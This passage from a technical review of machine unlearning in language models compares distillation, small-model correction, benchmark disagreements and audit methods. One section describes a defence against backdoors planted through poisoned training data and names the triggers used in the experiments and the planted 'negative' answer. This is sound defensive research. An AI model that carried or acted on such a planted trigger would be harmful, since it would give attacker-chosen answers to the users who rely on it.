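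Adjusting the correction strength, α, at every token need not be much slower than keeping it fixed. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) describes a fine-tuning method that searches for a new α at each token, trying up to 20 values. It ran about 2.5 times slower than a 13B model alone, a similar speed to the method with a fixed α. Adjusting α this way could help with unlearning, where the best value may differ between prompts.

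Speculative decoding can recover some of the lost time. A small model drafts a block of tokens, the other models check the block in one pass, and the system keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement. Mitchell and colleagues used it with a 70B model and a pair of 7B models. On questions from a Reddit forum, drafting eight tokens at a time raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The 70B model alone generated 9.3 tokens per second, but it had no drafting model, which would have sped it up too. In unlearning, q could draft the tokens, and the speedup would depend on how often they agree with the corrected target.

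Running the small models only where they matter might also reduce computation. Liu and colleagues found that their offset changed the most likely token at only 14 to 25 percent of positions, mostly near the start of an answer. But correcting just the first few tokens worked poorly, because the untuned large model then fell back into repetition. It would also be a bad rule for unlearning, because the word to suppress can come near the end, as in "Hina Ameen primarily contributes to the geology genre".

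### Training the correction into the target

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output distribution of another model or system, the teacher. In Merchant and Levy's version, the teacher is the complete three-model system and the student starts as a copy of the target:

1. The operator trains p and q, chooses α, and freezes P, p and q.
2. The software makes a second copy of P to serve as the student.
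3. It gives the teacher and the student the same text from the forget set. At each position, the teacher computes corrected probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the student computes its own.
4. It measures the distance between the two distributions and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.
5. After several passes over the forget set, the operator puts the student into service without the small models.

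The loss in step 4 is

loss = T² · KL(student, teacher)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The software divides both sets of logits by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distributions, so the less likely tokens count for more. The factor T² keeps the size of the updates roughly steady when T changes.

In the earlier invented example, the teacher at α = 1 assigns probabilities of 0.41 to historical fiction, 0.41 to romance and 0.18 to mystery. The student starts with the target model's probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With T = 1, the loss starts at 0.32 and reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The teacher gives the student a probability to match for every answer, whereas gradient ascent only lowers the probability of the unwanted one.

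Merchant and Levy distilled only the linear form. The rank form would not work with this loss, because its blocked tokens would make the divergence infinite. Distillation also fixes α, so changing it requires another training run, while the operator of a live system can change it at any time. For the news articles in MUSE, they distilled with an α of 0.85, halfway between the best values for questions and for memorized passages.

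*DUET* (2026) uses a different teacher, corrected by context added to its prompt. The student copies the resulting changes in raw logits only for the teacher's most likely tokens. The same restriction might suit a small pair, since differences between p and q on very unlikely tokens are often noise.

### What distillation cost on TOFU

Merchant and Levy distilled their correction into Llama 3.1 8B in ten passes over the forget set, with α = 1.5 and T = 1.5. The table uses the same scales as the earlier results for 20 authors.

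| Model or method | Aggregate | Memorization (reversed) | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, live | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.07 |

The distilled model scored 0.05 lower than the live system on both the aggregate and utility. The drop in the aggregate is well outside the margin of error, but the drop in utility is less certain because the 99 percent confidence intervals overlap (0.92 to 0.98 for the distilled model and 0.96 to 1.04 for the live system). The distilled model still came closer to the retrained model than NPO did, mainly because it kept more utility and left less evidence for a membership attack.

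UNDIAL also uses distillation, but it trains the target on the target's own adjusted logits, without small models. It preserved utility completely, but its privacy score was barely above the uncorrected target's 0.38. The good result with the small pair therefore depends on what the teacher supplies as well as on distillation.

On TOFU, most of the learning rates and temperatures in Merchant and Levy's search gave a higher aggregate score than any earlier method. On MUSE, the scores varied less smoothly with these settings, which made good settings harder to find. An operator without a retrained model would have to choose the learning rate, the temperature and α.

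They also tested successive deletion requests on MUSE, distilling again for each new batch of news. The model's performance on the retain set and on the first batch held up well. This is weak evidence for distillation in particular, since every method except gradient difference performed equally well within the margin of error.

### Which layers the training would change

A student could learn to hide an answer by changing only its last layers, while earlier layers still retrieve the fact. Merchant and Levy looked for signs of this by computing the gradient of the distillation loss on the unmodified target, without updating the model. The gradient for each weight indicates how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. The gradients reached every part of the network and were largest in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models often store factual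 associations. Merchant and Levy conclude that distillation does more than patch the final layers.

The measurement shows only that, at the start of training, the loss is sensitive to weights in the middle layers. It does not show which weights training changed, because the researchers made no updates in this test. A large gradient also does not guarantee a large change, because AdamW, a common training algorithm, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Layers with small gradients can therefore change almost as much as layers with large ones.

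Comparing the student's weights with the target's would show where training changed the model, but even a large change in the middle layers could leave the fact in place and only weaken the path from the question to the answer. A more direct test would be to put the target's original middle layers back into the student and see whether the answers return. Trying to recover the answers by repeatedly questioning the distilled model provides separate evidence.

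### When distillation saves computation

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the output and four to work out how the weights should change. For e passes over a forget set of d tokens, Merchant and Levy count 6N operations per token for the student and 4n for running the two small models. The live system avoids this expense but spends an extra 4n operations on every token it processes in service. Distillation therefore uses less computation overall once

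tokens served > (6N + 4n) · e · d / 4n

For an 8B target, a 1B pair, ten passes and a forget set of 1 million tokens:

(48 billion + 4 billion) · 10 · 1 million / 4 billion = 130 million tokens

If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, counting the user's question, this is 130,000 exchanges. Both options require training p and q, so including that training would not change the result.

The formula leaves out the frozen target, which is part of the teacher and needs another 2N operations per token. Including these operations raises the break-even point to 170 million tokens. But neither the teacher nor the text changes, so the operator can compute the teacher's outputs once and reuse them in all ten passes, which lowers the break-even point to 125 million tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the saved outputs would take up about 256 gigabytes.

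Other choices change the threshold much more. A 1B pair adds little to the compute needed to run a 70B target, so distillation would break even only after 1.06 billion tokens. Trying 20 combinations of learning rate and temperature for the 8B model would raise the threshold from 130 million tokens to 2.6 billion. Frequent deletion requests also favour live correction, because each one needs its own distillation run. With a million tokens to forget each time, the service would have to process an average of 130 million tokens per deletion request for distillation to break even.

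Operation counts also leave out the hardware that training requires. Distillation requires training the large model, which live correction avoids. In the UCD experiment, this training took twice as many large GPUs as running the large model with the small pair. Merchant and Levy recommend live correction for small jobs such as a single backtest.

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot rely on live correction, because anyone who downloads the target can run it without the small models. Distillation avoids this problem by training the correction into the target. It also lets the operator delete p, which has learned the forget set. But the original target learned the same data, so a person who wants her records erased has reason to ask whether the operator has deleted the original model too.

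### Removing a planted response with a small teacher

In Merchant and Levy's distillation, the large target is part of the teacher. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, used a single small model as the teacher. Their method, W2SDefense, removes a backdoor, a response that an attacker planted by altering some of the training examples. A poisoned model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, then gives the attacker's chosen answer. The triggers in the main tests were the letters "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and a particular grammatical structure. For film reviews, the planted answer was "negative".

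The researchers imagine someone who downloads a poisoned model and fine-tunes it for a classification task with LoRA, using clean data. LoRA trains relatively few weights, so the backdoor often survives. W2SDefense adds a small teacher:

1. The user downloads a small model from a trusted source and fine-tunes all its weights on the clean data. The main experiments used BERT, with 110 million weights. An added layer makes the teacher's internal vectors the same length as the student's.
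2. The user trains LoRA additions to the poisoned model on the clean data, with the small model as teacher.

The student's loss has three parts:

loss = w₁ · label error + w₂ · output distance + w₃ · feature distance

The label error is the ordinary loss on the correct answers. The output distance is the divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions. The feature distance is the average squared distance between the two models' final hidden states, the vectors from which each model computes its answer. Reducing this distance is called feature alignment.

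Zhao and colleagues tested students with 7 or 8 billion weights. The attack success rate is the percentage of inputs with a trigger that receive the planted answer. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Trigger | Accuracy, LoRA alone | Accuracy, W2SDefense | Attack success, LoRA alone | Attack success, W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Letters | 96.1 | 95.8 | 99.8 | 2.2 |
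| Film reviews | Sentence | 95.7 | 96.1 | 99.9 | 9.8 |
| Film reviews | Grammar | 96.2 | 95.6 | 17.3 | 15.6 |
| News topics | Letters | 92.9 | 90.7 | 83.6 | 7.1 |
| News topics | Sentence | 93.1 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 8.7 |
| News topics | Grammar | 91.1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 37.6 |

The method worked well against triggers made of fixed letters or sentences but less well against the grammatical trigger. On news topics, the grammatical trigger still succeeded 46.8 percent of the time with another student, Vicuna 7B. On film reviews, LoRA training alone had mostly disabled it, so the small improvement there is weak evidence of the teacher's effect.

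Feature alignment accounts for most of the drop in attack success. With the sentence trigger on film reviews, training Llama 3 on the labels alone left attack success at 99.9 percent. Adding the output distance lowered it to 84.3 percent, while adding the feature distance instead lowered it to 5.4 percent. A likely reason is that the poisoned model already classifies clean reviews correctly, so its outputs resemble the teacher's and training it to match them changes it little. Its internal vectors may still differ from those of a model that never had the backdoor.

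The teacher can be very small compared with the student. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and report attack success below 10 percent at every size. Attack success on the 14B model, which is more than 100 times as large as BERT, fell from 100 to 3.4 percent. However, the row for the 7B model repeats the Llama 3 figures from their main results, so at least one entry is probably a mistake.

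These numbers do not show that such a small teacher could remove facts. A backdoor links a trigger to one planted answer, and little else in the model depends on that link. The correct behaviour is also easy to define, because the model should ignore the trigger and classify the text, which BERT can do. Removing a fact has no such simple target. A small teacher cannot demonstrate the right uncertainty about the fact while also matching everything else the large model knows.

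The two tasks also need different training text. W2SDefense uses only clean examples, so the defender does not have to know the trigger. Merchant and Levy's distillation needs the forget set, because the teacher and the target differ mainly on that material.

### What the student can lose

In W2SDefense, the teacher has far less knowledge than the student, and feature alignment pulls the student's final vectors towards the teacher's. The label error limits the damage to task performance. Zhao and colleagues gave it a weight of 1 or 5, compared with 0.001 or 0.2 for the other parts of the training loss. When they applied the method to models without a backdoor, average accuracy on film reviews was 0.12 points higher than with LoRA alone, but on news topics Llama 3 lost 2 to 3 points with two of the three triggers.

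The experiments measured accuracy only on the task the student was trained on. They do not show whether a student trained on film reviews can still write code or answer history questions, which a BERT classifier cannot teach it. Anyone who wants to remove one fact from a general assistant would need to know this, though it matters little if the model is only needed as a classifier.

In distilled Divergence Decoding, the teacher contains the large model and had a utility of 1.00 on TOFU, while the student scored 0.95. If that drop is real, it probably comes from the training, which uses only the forget set. No part of the loss penalizes changes to answers about other subjects.

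The small models can still introduce errors. If p and q differ by accident on text in the forget set, the student learns that difference and keeps it after the operator removes the small models. A high α increases this risk. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on visual reasoning, raising α towards 1.5 moved the large model's accuracy towards that of the small tuned model. The risk should be smaller in unlearning, where p and q ideally agree on everything outside the forget set.

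*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) uses an 8-layer teacher to remove knowledge from a 56-layer image classifier. The researchers train the teacher only on retained images similar to those in the forget set, then use its predictions as the forget set's labels when training the classifier. A separate part of the loss preserves the classifier's performance on the retain set, so the teacher does not directly affect the rest of the classifier's knowledge.

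Merchant and Levy's distillation could include a similar term, but training would then take more compute. If the retain set is nine times as large as the forget set, as in TOFU, and the student makes ten passes over both, the break-even point in the 8B example rises from 130 million tokens to about 1.2 billion.

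## Checking whether the knowledge is gone and what was lost with it

Published results on unlearning guided by small models contradict each other. Huang and colleagues found that offset unlearning kept more utility than direct fine-tuning with three of their four objectives, and Ji and colleagues found that ULD lost no utility. When Merchant and Levy compared both methods with their own on TOFU, offset unlearning kept 13 percent of the target model's utility and ULD kept 42 percent. Ji and colleagues also re-ran offset unlearning, and in one test it kept no utility.

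The table gives utility as a share of the target's utility before unlearning, so the studies can be compared. Forget quality is the p-value from TOFU's statistical test. The aggregate score comes from the OpenUnlearning package, and the retrained model's aggregate score was 0.78.

| Method | Who ran and tuned it | Target | Assistant | Authors to forget | Utility kept | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
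| Offset, gradient ascent with KL penalty | Huang and colleagues (own method, tuned rate) | Llama 2 13B | 7B | 10 | 81% | Forget-set ROUGE 39.6 (retrained model 38.9) |
| Offset, gradient ascent with KL penalty | Ji and colleagues (fixed rate) | Llama 2 7B | 7B or larger | 10 | 0% | Forget quality 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Offset, NPO with KL penalty | Ji and colleagues (fixed rate) | Llama 2 7B | 7B or larger | 10 | 95% | Forget quality 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
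| Offset | Merchant and Levy (tuned rate) | Llama 3.1 8B | Not stated | 20 | 13% | Aggregate 0.28 |
| ULD | Ji and colleagues (own method) | Llama 2 7B | 1.1–1.3B | 20 | 100% | Forget quality 0.48 |
| ULD | Merchant and Levy (tuned rate) | Llama 3.1 8B | Not stated | 20 | 42% | Aggregate 0.40 |
| Direct NPO | Ji and colleagues (fixed rate) | Llama 2 7B | None | 20 | 42% | Forget quality 0.09 |
| Direct NPO | Merchant and Levy (tuned rate) | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 20 | 82% | Aggregate 0.67 |
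| Direct gradient ascent | Ji and colleagues (fixed rate) | Llama 2 7B | None | 20 | 0% | Forget quality 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Direct gradient ascent | Merchant and Levy (tuned rate) | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 20 | 87% | Aggregate 0.63 |

### Why the papers disagree

The size of the target model explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. With 10 authors to forget, direct fine-tuning by gradient ascent with a KL penalty kept 54 percent of the utility of Huang and colleagues' 13B target and 56 percent of the utility of Ji and colleagues' 7B target. The offset version of the same objective kept 81 percent in one study and none in the other.

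The stopping rule is a more likely cause. Huang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until ROUGE on the forget set matched the retrained model's. Ji and colleagues trained at a fixed learning rate for ten epochs and reported the epoch with the highest forget quality, regardless of its utility. In their offset run that kept no utility, the reported model had a ROUGE of 1.2 on the forget set, compared with 39.3 for the retrained model, so training had gone far past the point where Huang and colleagues would have stopped.

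Ji and colleagues' offset runs also did not use a small assistant. In the Harry Potter experiment, the target and the assistant were both Mistral 7B. For TOFU, the appendix names a Llama 2 chat model without giving its size, but the smallest in that family has 7 billion weights, as many as the target. A larger assistant should make the correction easier to learn, so the assistant's size probably did not cause the low scores. It does distort the comparison of hardware requirements, because the offset runs needed four graphics processors where every other method needed two, and an assistant with 1 billion weights would have used much less memory.

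The choice of objective made a large difference. With NPO and a KL penalty, the offset version kept 95 percent of utility for 10 authors and 77 percent for 20, while the direct version kept 77 and 52 percent. But the offset version's forget quality was far worse, at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ against 0.44 for 10 authors. Its ROUGE score of 37.3 on the forget set was close to the retrained model's, so ROUGE would not have revealed the problem. Giving the offset method ULD's rewritten training data did not help, and with 20 authors its utility fell from 0.48 to 0.24.

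The direct methods' results depended heavily on tuning. Gradient ascent destroyed the model at Ji and colleagues' learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Merchant and Levy used a fifth of that rate, stopped after three epochs and kept 87 percent of utility. The models also differed, but the contrast shows that a bad score is weak evidence against a method when nobody has searched for good settings.

Merchant and Levy did tune the two older small-model methods, and the component scores partly show what went wrong. Offset unlearning had a reversed memorization score of 0.78, well above the retrained model's 0.53, so it had over-unlearned. A gentler setting might have kept more utility. ULD scored 0.40, so it had forgotten too little, but it had also lost more than half its utility, and changing the strength of the subtraction could not fix both problems.

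Missing training data may account for part of ULD's result. The method depends on paraphrases and wrong answers, and Ji and colleagues warn that suitable ones can be hard to create for a new dataset. But when they removed all of this data in their own test, ULD still kept about 85 percent of its utility. Either something else in the re-run differed, or the change of benchmark software matters more than it seems to.

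Two other published unlearning methods in Merchant and Levy's re-run, LUNAR and GUARD, had memorization scores of 0.01, the same as the untouched target. Either these methods do nothing on TOFU or the re-run failed to reproduce them. Similar problems could have affected ULD and offset unlearning, so their scores are better read as an outside group's results than as the limit of what those methods can do.

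The scoring also changed between the two studies. OpenUnlearning penalizes incoherent answers to questions about the forget set, while TOFU's original utility score covers only questions outside it. A model that writes gibberish about a forgotten author would therefore lose points under OpenUnlearning's scoring but not under TOFU's original utility score.

Studies also disagree in this way about methods that don't use a small model. UNDIAL, the self-distillation method mentioned earlier, preserved all of the model's utility in Merchant and Levy's experiment but did poorly on privacy. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested it on the same 20 authors with an 8B Llama 3 model and found the reverse, with a perfect leakage score but a retention score of only 0.49, compared with over 0.98 for the best methods. The privacy results can both be right because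 the two studies simulated different attacks. Merchant and Levy's attack uses the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed text, while Tiwary and colleagues' uses only the answers the model writes. A model can write ordinary-looking answers while its probabilities still reveal what it was trained on.

### Which comparisons survive

Comparisons are safest when one group ran both methods with similar care. Huang and colleagues compared offset and direct versions of each objective on the same target at the same level of forgetting, so their results do not depend on another group's re-run of either method. The offset versions did better on real authors with some objectives but worse on the remaining invented authors with all of them.

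Divergence Decoding also keeps its lead over direct fine-tuning on TOFU. Its linear form matched the retrained model's aggregate score and kept all of the target model's utility, while NPO fell short on both even after a proper hyperparameter search. The lead may shrink in other settings, because here the two small models had the advantage of learning from the same questions as the target.

ULD did better than offset unlearning in both studies that compared them. In Merchant and Levy's table, the 99 percent confidence intervals for the two methods' aggregate scores do not overlap, although the gap is much smaller than the one Ji and colleagues found. It is unclear whether ULD does better than NPO, since the two studies ranked them in opposite order.

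The re-runs do not support a general claim that small models make unlearning safer. Based on Merchant and Levy's figures, someone who can change the target model's weights would do better with carefully tuned gradient ascent, the crudest method, than with either of the small-model methods from 2024.

### What remains in the target

All these scores measure what a system outputs. Live correction never changes the target's weights, so anyone who runs the target without the small models gets all the knowledge back immediately. This could happen by accident, for example if a server fails to load the small models or another team builds a product on the same stored target.

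Huang and colleagues list privacy protection among the advantages of offset unlearning because the operator does not have to store sensitive data after training. The operator can delete the forget set file, but still stores a model that can reproduce its contents.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Ren and colleagues say it depends on whether the aim is legal erasure or a filter for harmful knowledge. Merchant and Levy argue that in many practical cases, including erasure requests and copyright violations, changing the weights is unnecessary and harms the model more than steering does. Their evidence is benchmark scores, which all measure outputs. Such scores can show that steering does less damage, but not what a law about stored data requires.

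Correcting a model's output as it runs can resolve a publisher's copyright complaint about a chatbot reproducing its articles, if the chatbot stops doing so. It doesn't address a complaint about using the articles in training, because the trained model stays in service. It also doesn't change the summary of training data that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish.

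Erasure of personal data is the hardest case for live correction. Whether a model's weights count as a copy of the data is a legal question, and a regulator who decides that they do will not accept a filter in front of an intact target model. Qiu and colleagues describe SISA, which offers firmer guarantees. The developer splits the training data into parts and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that stage, before adding each one. When someone requests deletion, the developer restarts training from a checkpoint saved before that person's data was added. The procedure itself guarantees removal, so nobody has to infer it from the model's answers. But the developer has to plan for this from the start, and researchers have mostly applied it to later stages of training because the original training is too large.

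Suppressing dangerous knowledge can work as long as every user goes through the corrected system. The risk comes from people who can bypass it, such as a thief who copies the weights or an employee with server access. Publishing the weights gives everyone that access. By contrast, a researcher running a financial backtest has no reason to switch off her own correction, so it hardly matters to her what the target model still knows.

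### Whether changing the weights removes more

Distillation changes the target's weights, which makes removal possible but does not guarantee it. According to Ren and colleagues, no theory yet guarantees that gradient ascent and its variants remove the influence of training data, and growing evidence suggests that they often only suppress it. Models that fail a question in its original wording can still answer it when it is reworded. Later fine-tuning can also bring knowledge back, even when the new data does not contain it.

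They point out that unlearning with LoRA cannot erase anything, whatever the training objective, because the original weights stay frozen and LoRA only adds to them. This applies to the direct fine-tuning in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which used LoRA throughout. Both methods compared there left the target model's original weights intact.

Ren and colleagues also describe a study in which unlearning worked equally well when the researchers modified randomly chosen regions of the model. This casts doubt on efforts to find the right region to change. It also weakens the argument that distilled Divergence Decoding goes deeper than the output, which relies on the fact that its gradients were largest in the middle layers. If training anywhere in the network can produce the same scores, then neither the scores nor the location of the changes shows that a fact is gone.

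A better test would give the distilled model and the retrained model the same further training, then compare how accurately each answers questions about the forget set. If the distilled model learns the facts much faster, it had kept something that the retrained model never had. Merchant and Levy instead tested whether repeated questioning brings out the answers, which is easier to measure.

### Asking the same question many times

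Most unlearning scores are based on one answer per question. Ji and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so their models gave the same answer every time. Commercial services usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who gets a wrong answer can ask again and may get a different one.

If each answer reveals a fact with probability s, the chance that at least one of K independent answers reveals it is

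1 − (1 − s)^K

Suppose a corrected model gives a person's real birthplace in 3 percent of its answers, while the retrained model gives it by chance in 0.1 percent. A test with one answer per question would rarely tell the two apart. Over 30 answers, the corrected model has a 60 percent chance of giving the birthplace at least once, and the retrained model has a 3 percent chance.

In 2025, Reisizadeh and colleagues introduced a measure based on this idea, Leak@K, which tests whether forgotten information appears in any of several generated answers. The result means little without a retrained model for comparison, because some facts are easy to guess. In the earlier invented example, the retrained model gives an author's true genre a probability of 0.25. It therefore has a 94 percent chance of naming that genre at least once in ten tries, even though it has read nothing about the author.

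Merchant and Levy applied Leak@K to TOFU and reported that the distilled form of Divergence Decoding matched the retrained model, while the live linear and rank forms were "competitive". They concluded that distillation is more than a brittle surface correction and that the removed information is hard to recover even under repeated adversarial prompting.

The first result is valuable because matching the retrained model is the right standard, and many methods that pass single-answer tests might not meet it. But the result does not show that the facts are gone from the weights. A model that has learned to give a fact a low enough probability will pass no matter how many times someone samples from it, and it may still be able to relearn the fact quickly.

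The word "competitive" is harder to interpret, since a system can differ from the retrained model by leaking more or less. The rank form can still leak, even though it gives blocked tokens zero probability, because it chooses which tokens to block at each step based on the text so far. When sampling takes the answer down an unusual path, the small models may fail to detect that the fact is coming, or the target may express it in words that the small models did not learn to associate with it. Drawing more samples produces more of these paths.

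### Larger requests and repeated ones

A method that works for 20 authors may fail for 2,000, and a model that survives one round of unlearning may not survive ten. Ji and colleagues' results on TOFU show the effect of size on a small scale. Utility at their fixed learning rate, starting from 0.62 in each case, was as follows:

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0 |
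| NPO with retain loss | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Offset, NPO with KL penalty | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| ULD | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The scores for NPO and offset unlearning do not fall steadily, which is another sign of how much these results vary between runs. ULD's utility stayed flat, but its ROUGE on the remaining authors declined as the unlearning request grew.

Besides the test of successive requests on MUSE's news articles described earlier, Merchant and Levy ran one with forget sets of increasing size. Both tests measured performance on the retain set and on the first forget set, which is sensible because later rounds of training could restore knowledge removed earlier. In both tests, every method except gradient difference maintained its performance, within the margin of error.

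Merchant and Levy's scoring makes it easy to do well on these tests. The score is the distance from a method's own starting performance, so it measures change and ignores quality. On MUSE's news articles, plain gradient ascent had reduced a model's performance on every question to zero before a second request arrived. Such a model cannot get worse, so it would look perfectly stable. The MUSE paper measured utility itself and, as described earlier, found that it tended to fall over repeated rounds. Merchant and Levy later cite their tests as evidence that numerous requests are a problem for traditional methods, but the results are within the margin of error and do not support that.

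A better argument for live correction is that the operator can answer each request by training a fresh q on all the remaining data (the retain set). No correction then builds on the previous one, so damage cannot accumulate across requests. However, each request requires a new training run on the whole retain set.

Keeping a separate pair of small models for every request avoids that problem but creates another. On an 8B target, each pair of 1B models adds 25 percent to the computation for every token, so four pairs would double it. The accidental differences between p and q would also add up across the pairs. Attaching a hundred pairs to one model would be impractical, and none of these studies tested more than one pair at a time.

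### Auditing a removal

A person who asks a company to delete her data cannot check any of this herself. Tiwary and colleagues argue that the provider owes her evidence, and they propose a measure of whether it can supply any. For each answer in the data, the provider computes

gap = average over the answer's tokens of (log P − log U)

where P is the original model's probability for the token and U is the unlearned model's. The gap should be large for the person's data and close to zero for data the model was supposed to keep. Auditability is the AUC with which the gap separates the two groups. A value of 1 means that every requested answer changed more than every retained one.

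Eleven unlearning methods were tested on TOFU and MUSE for auditability, forgetting, retention and leakage, and none did well on all four. On TOFU, NPO passed every test except retention. Gradient ascent could not be audited, because with 20 authors its gap separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.62.

None of the eleven methods corrects the target with auxiliary models, but the measure is easy to apply to those that do. Substituting the offset formula for U gives, for each token,

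log P − log U = α · (log p − log q) + log Z

where Z is the total by which the software divides to make the corrected probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example about an author's genre, the total was 0.653, and the gap for the true answer comes to 0.67. Apart from the rescaling, the gap is simply the disagreement between the two small models multiplied by α. A pair that reacts only to the forget set would therefore do very well in this audit.

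A system that filters the target model's output would do well on the audit even though the target still contains everything. The audit shows that the system's output changed more for one person's data than for other people's, and a filter can achieve that as easily as deletion can. A regulator who wants to know whether the company has erased the data would need to check which models the company still stores.

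Tiwary and colleagues' remedy has the same limitation. The first of its two stages, GapWiden, trains models from unlearning methods that fail the audit until the average gap on the forget set reaches 6. Because the gap is a difference in logarithms, this makes the typical token about 400 times less likely than before. A retrained model would show no such drop on ordinary words, so the stage over-unlearns by design and makes the deletion easier for outsiders to detect. For gradient ascent, the distance between an attacker's AUC and random guessing rose from 0.10 to 0.30.

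The second stage, GapVeil, hides this from users. The original model drafts each answer, and the software computes the draft's gap. If the gap is too large, the software rejects the draft, blocks its content words and has the original model try again, so every answer a user sees comes from the model that learned the data.

On TOFU with 20 authors, the two stages together raised the average retention score across the eleven methods from 0.63 to 0.96 and the leakage score (higher is better) from 0.75 to 0.99. But on MUSE's news articles, retention fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Tiwary and colleagues explain that the articles to forget and the articles to keep share many names and phrases, so the filter blocked correct answers. Divergence Decoding's rank form also blocks tokens, so it could have the same problem wherever the two sets overlap heavily.

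The paper's ethics statement warns that someone with access to the weights might use the widened gap to extract data that people had asked the provider to delete. This risk matters for operators of a small pair, because anyone who obtains p and q can compute their disagreement on any text without the target.

### A checklist

The following checks apply to live, distilled and text-only methods. The operator should run them on the system in the form users will access, with the same sampling settings. The operator should also test the target alone if anyone outside the operator's control could run it that way.

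1. Test related knowledge in both directions. Some facts follow from the forget set, such as the passport that goes with a birthplace, and these should disappear unless the retrained model could have worked them out from other data. Facts about similar people should stay. Qiu and colleagues note that removing everything about a person or a book is much harder than removing particular passages, because of its links to other things the model knows. Report the score on the closest neighbours separately, since a combined utility score can hide a large loss there.

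2. Reword the questions. Use phrasings that played no part in training the small models or in choosing α, and include short, indirect and foreign-language versions. As ULD's results without paraphrases showed, a method can suppress one wording of an answer and leave the others.

3. Sample many answers to each question and count how often the fact appears. Compare the count with that of a retrained model, or with questions about people the target has never encountered. A count of zero is suspicious if the fact is easy to guess.

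4. Measure general ability, but do not rely on it to reveal damage near the forget set. Huang and colleagues gave their models four standard tests of reasoning and common sense. The offset and direct versions of gradient ascent scored within 2.3 points of each other on all four, yet they differed far more on the remaining invented authors and on real authors, as described earlier.

5. Estimate the distance from a retrained model, and report forgetting, privacy and utility separately. Qiu and colleagues avoid the need for a retrained model by stating the goal differently: the model should no longer memorize the unwanted content and should preserve everything else. A model that fails every question about the forget set meets that goal, even if the retrained model would have guessed a quarter of the answers. Where no retrained model exists, the rehearsal on a smaller model described earlier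 can show how far the chosen method tends to overshoot.
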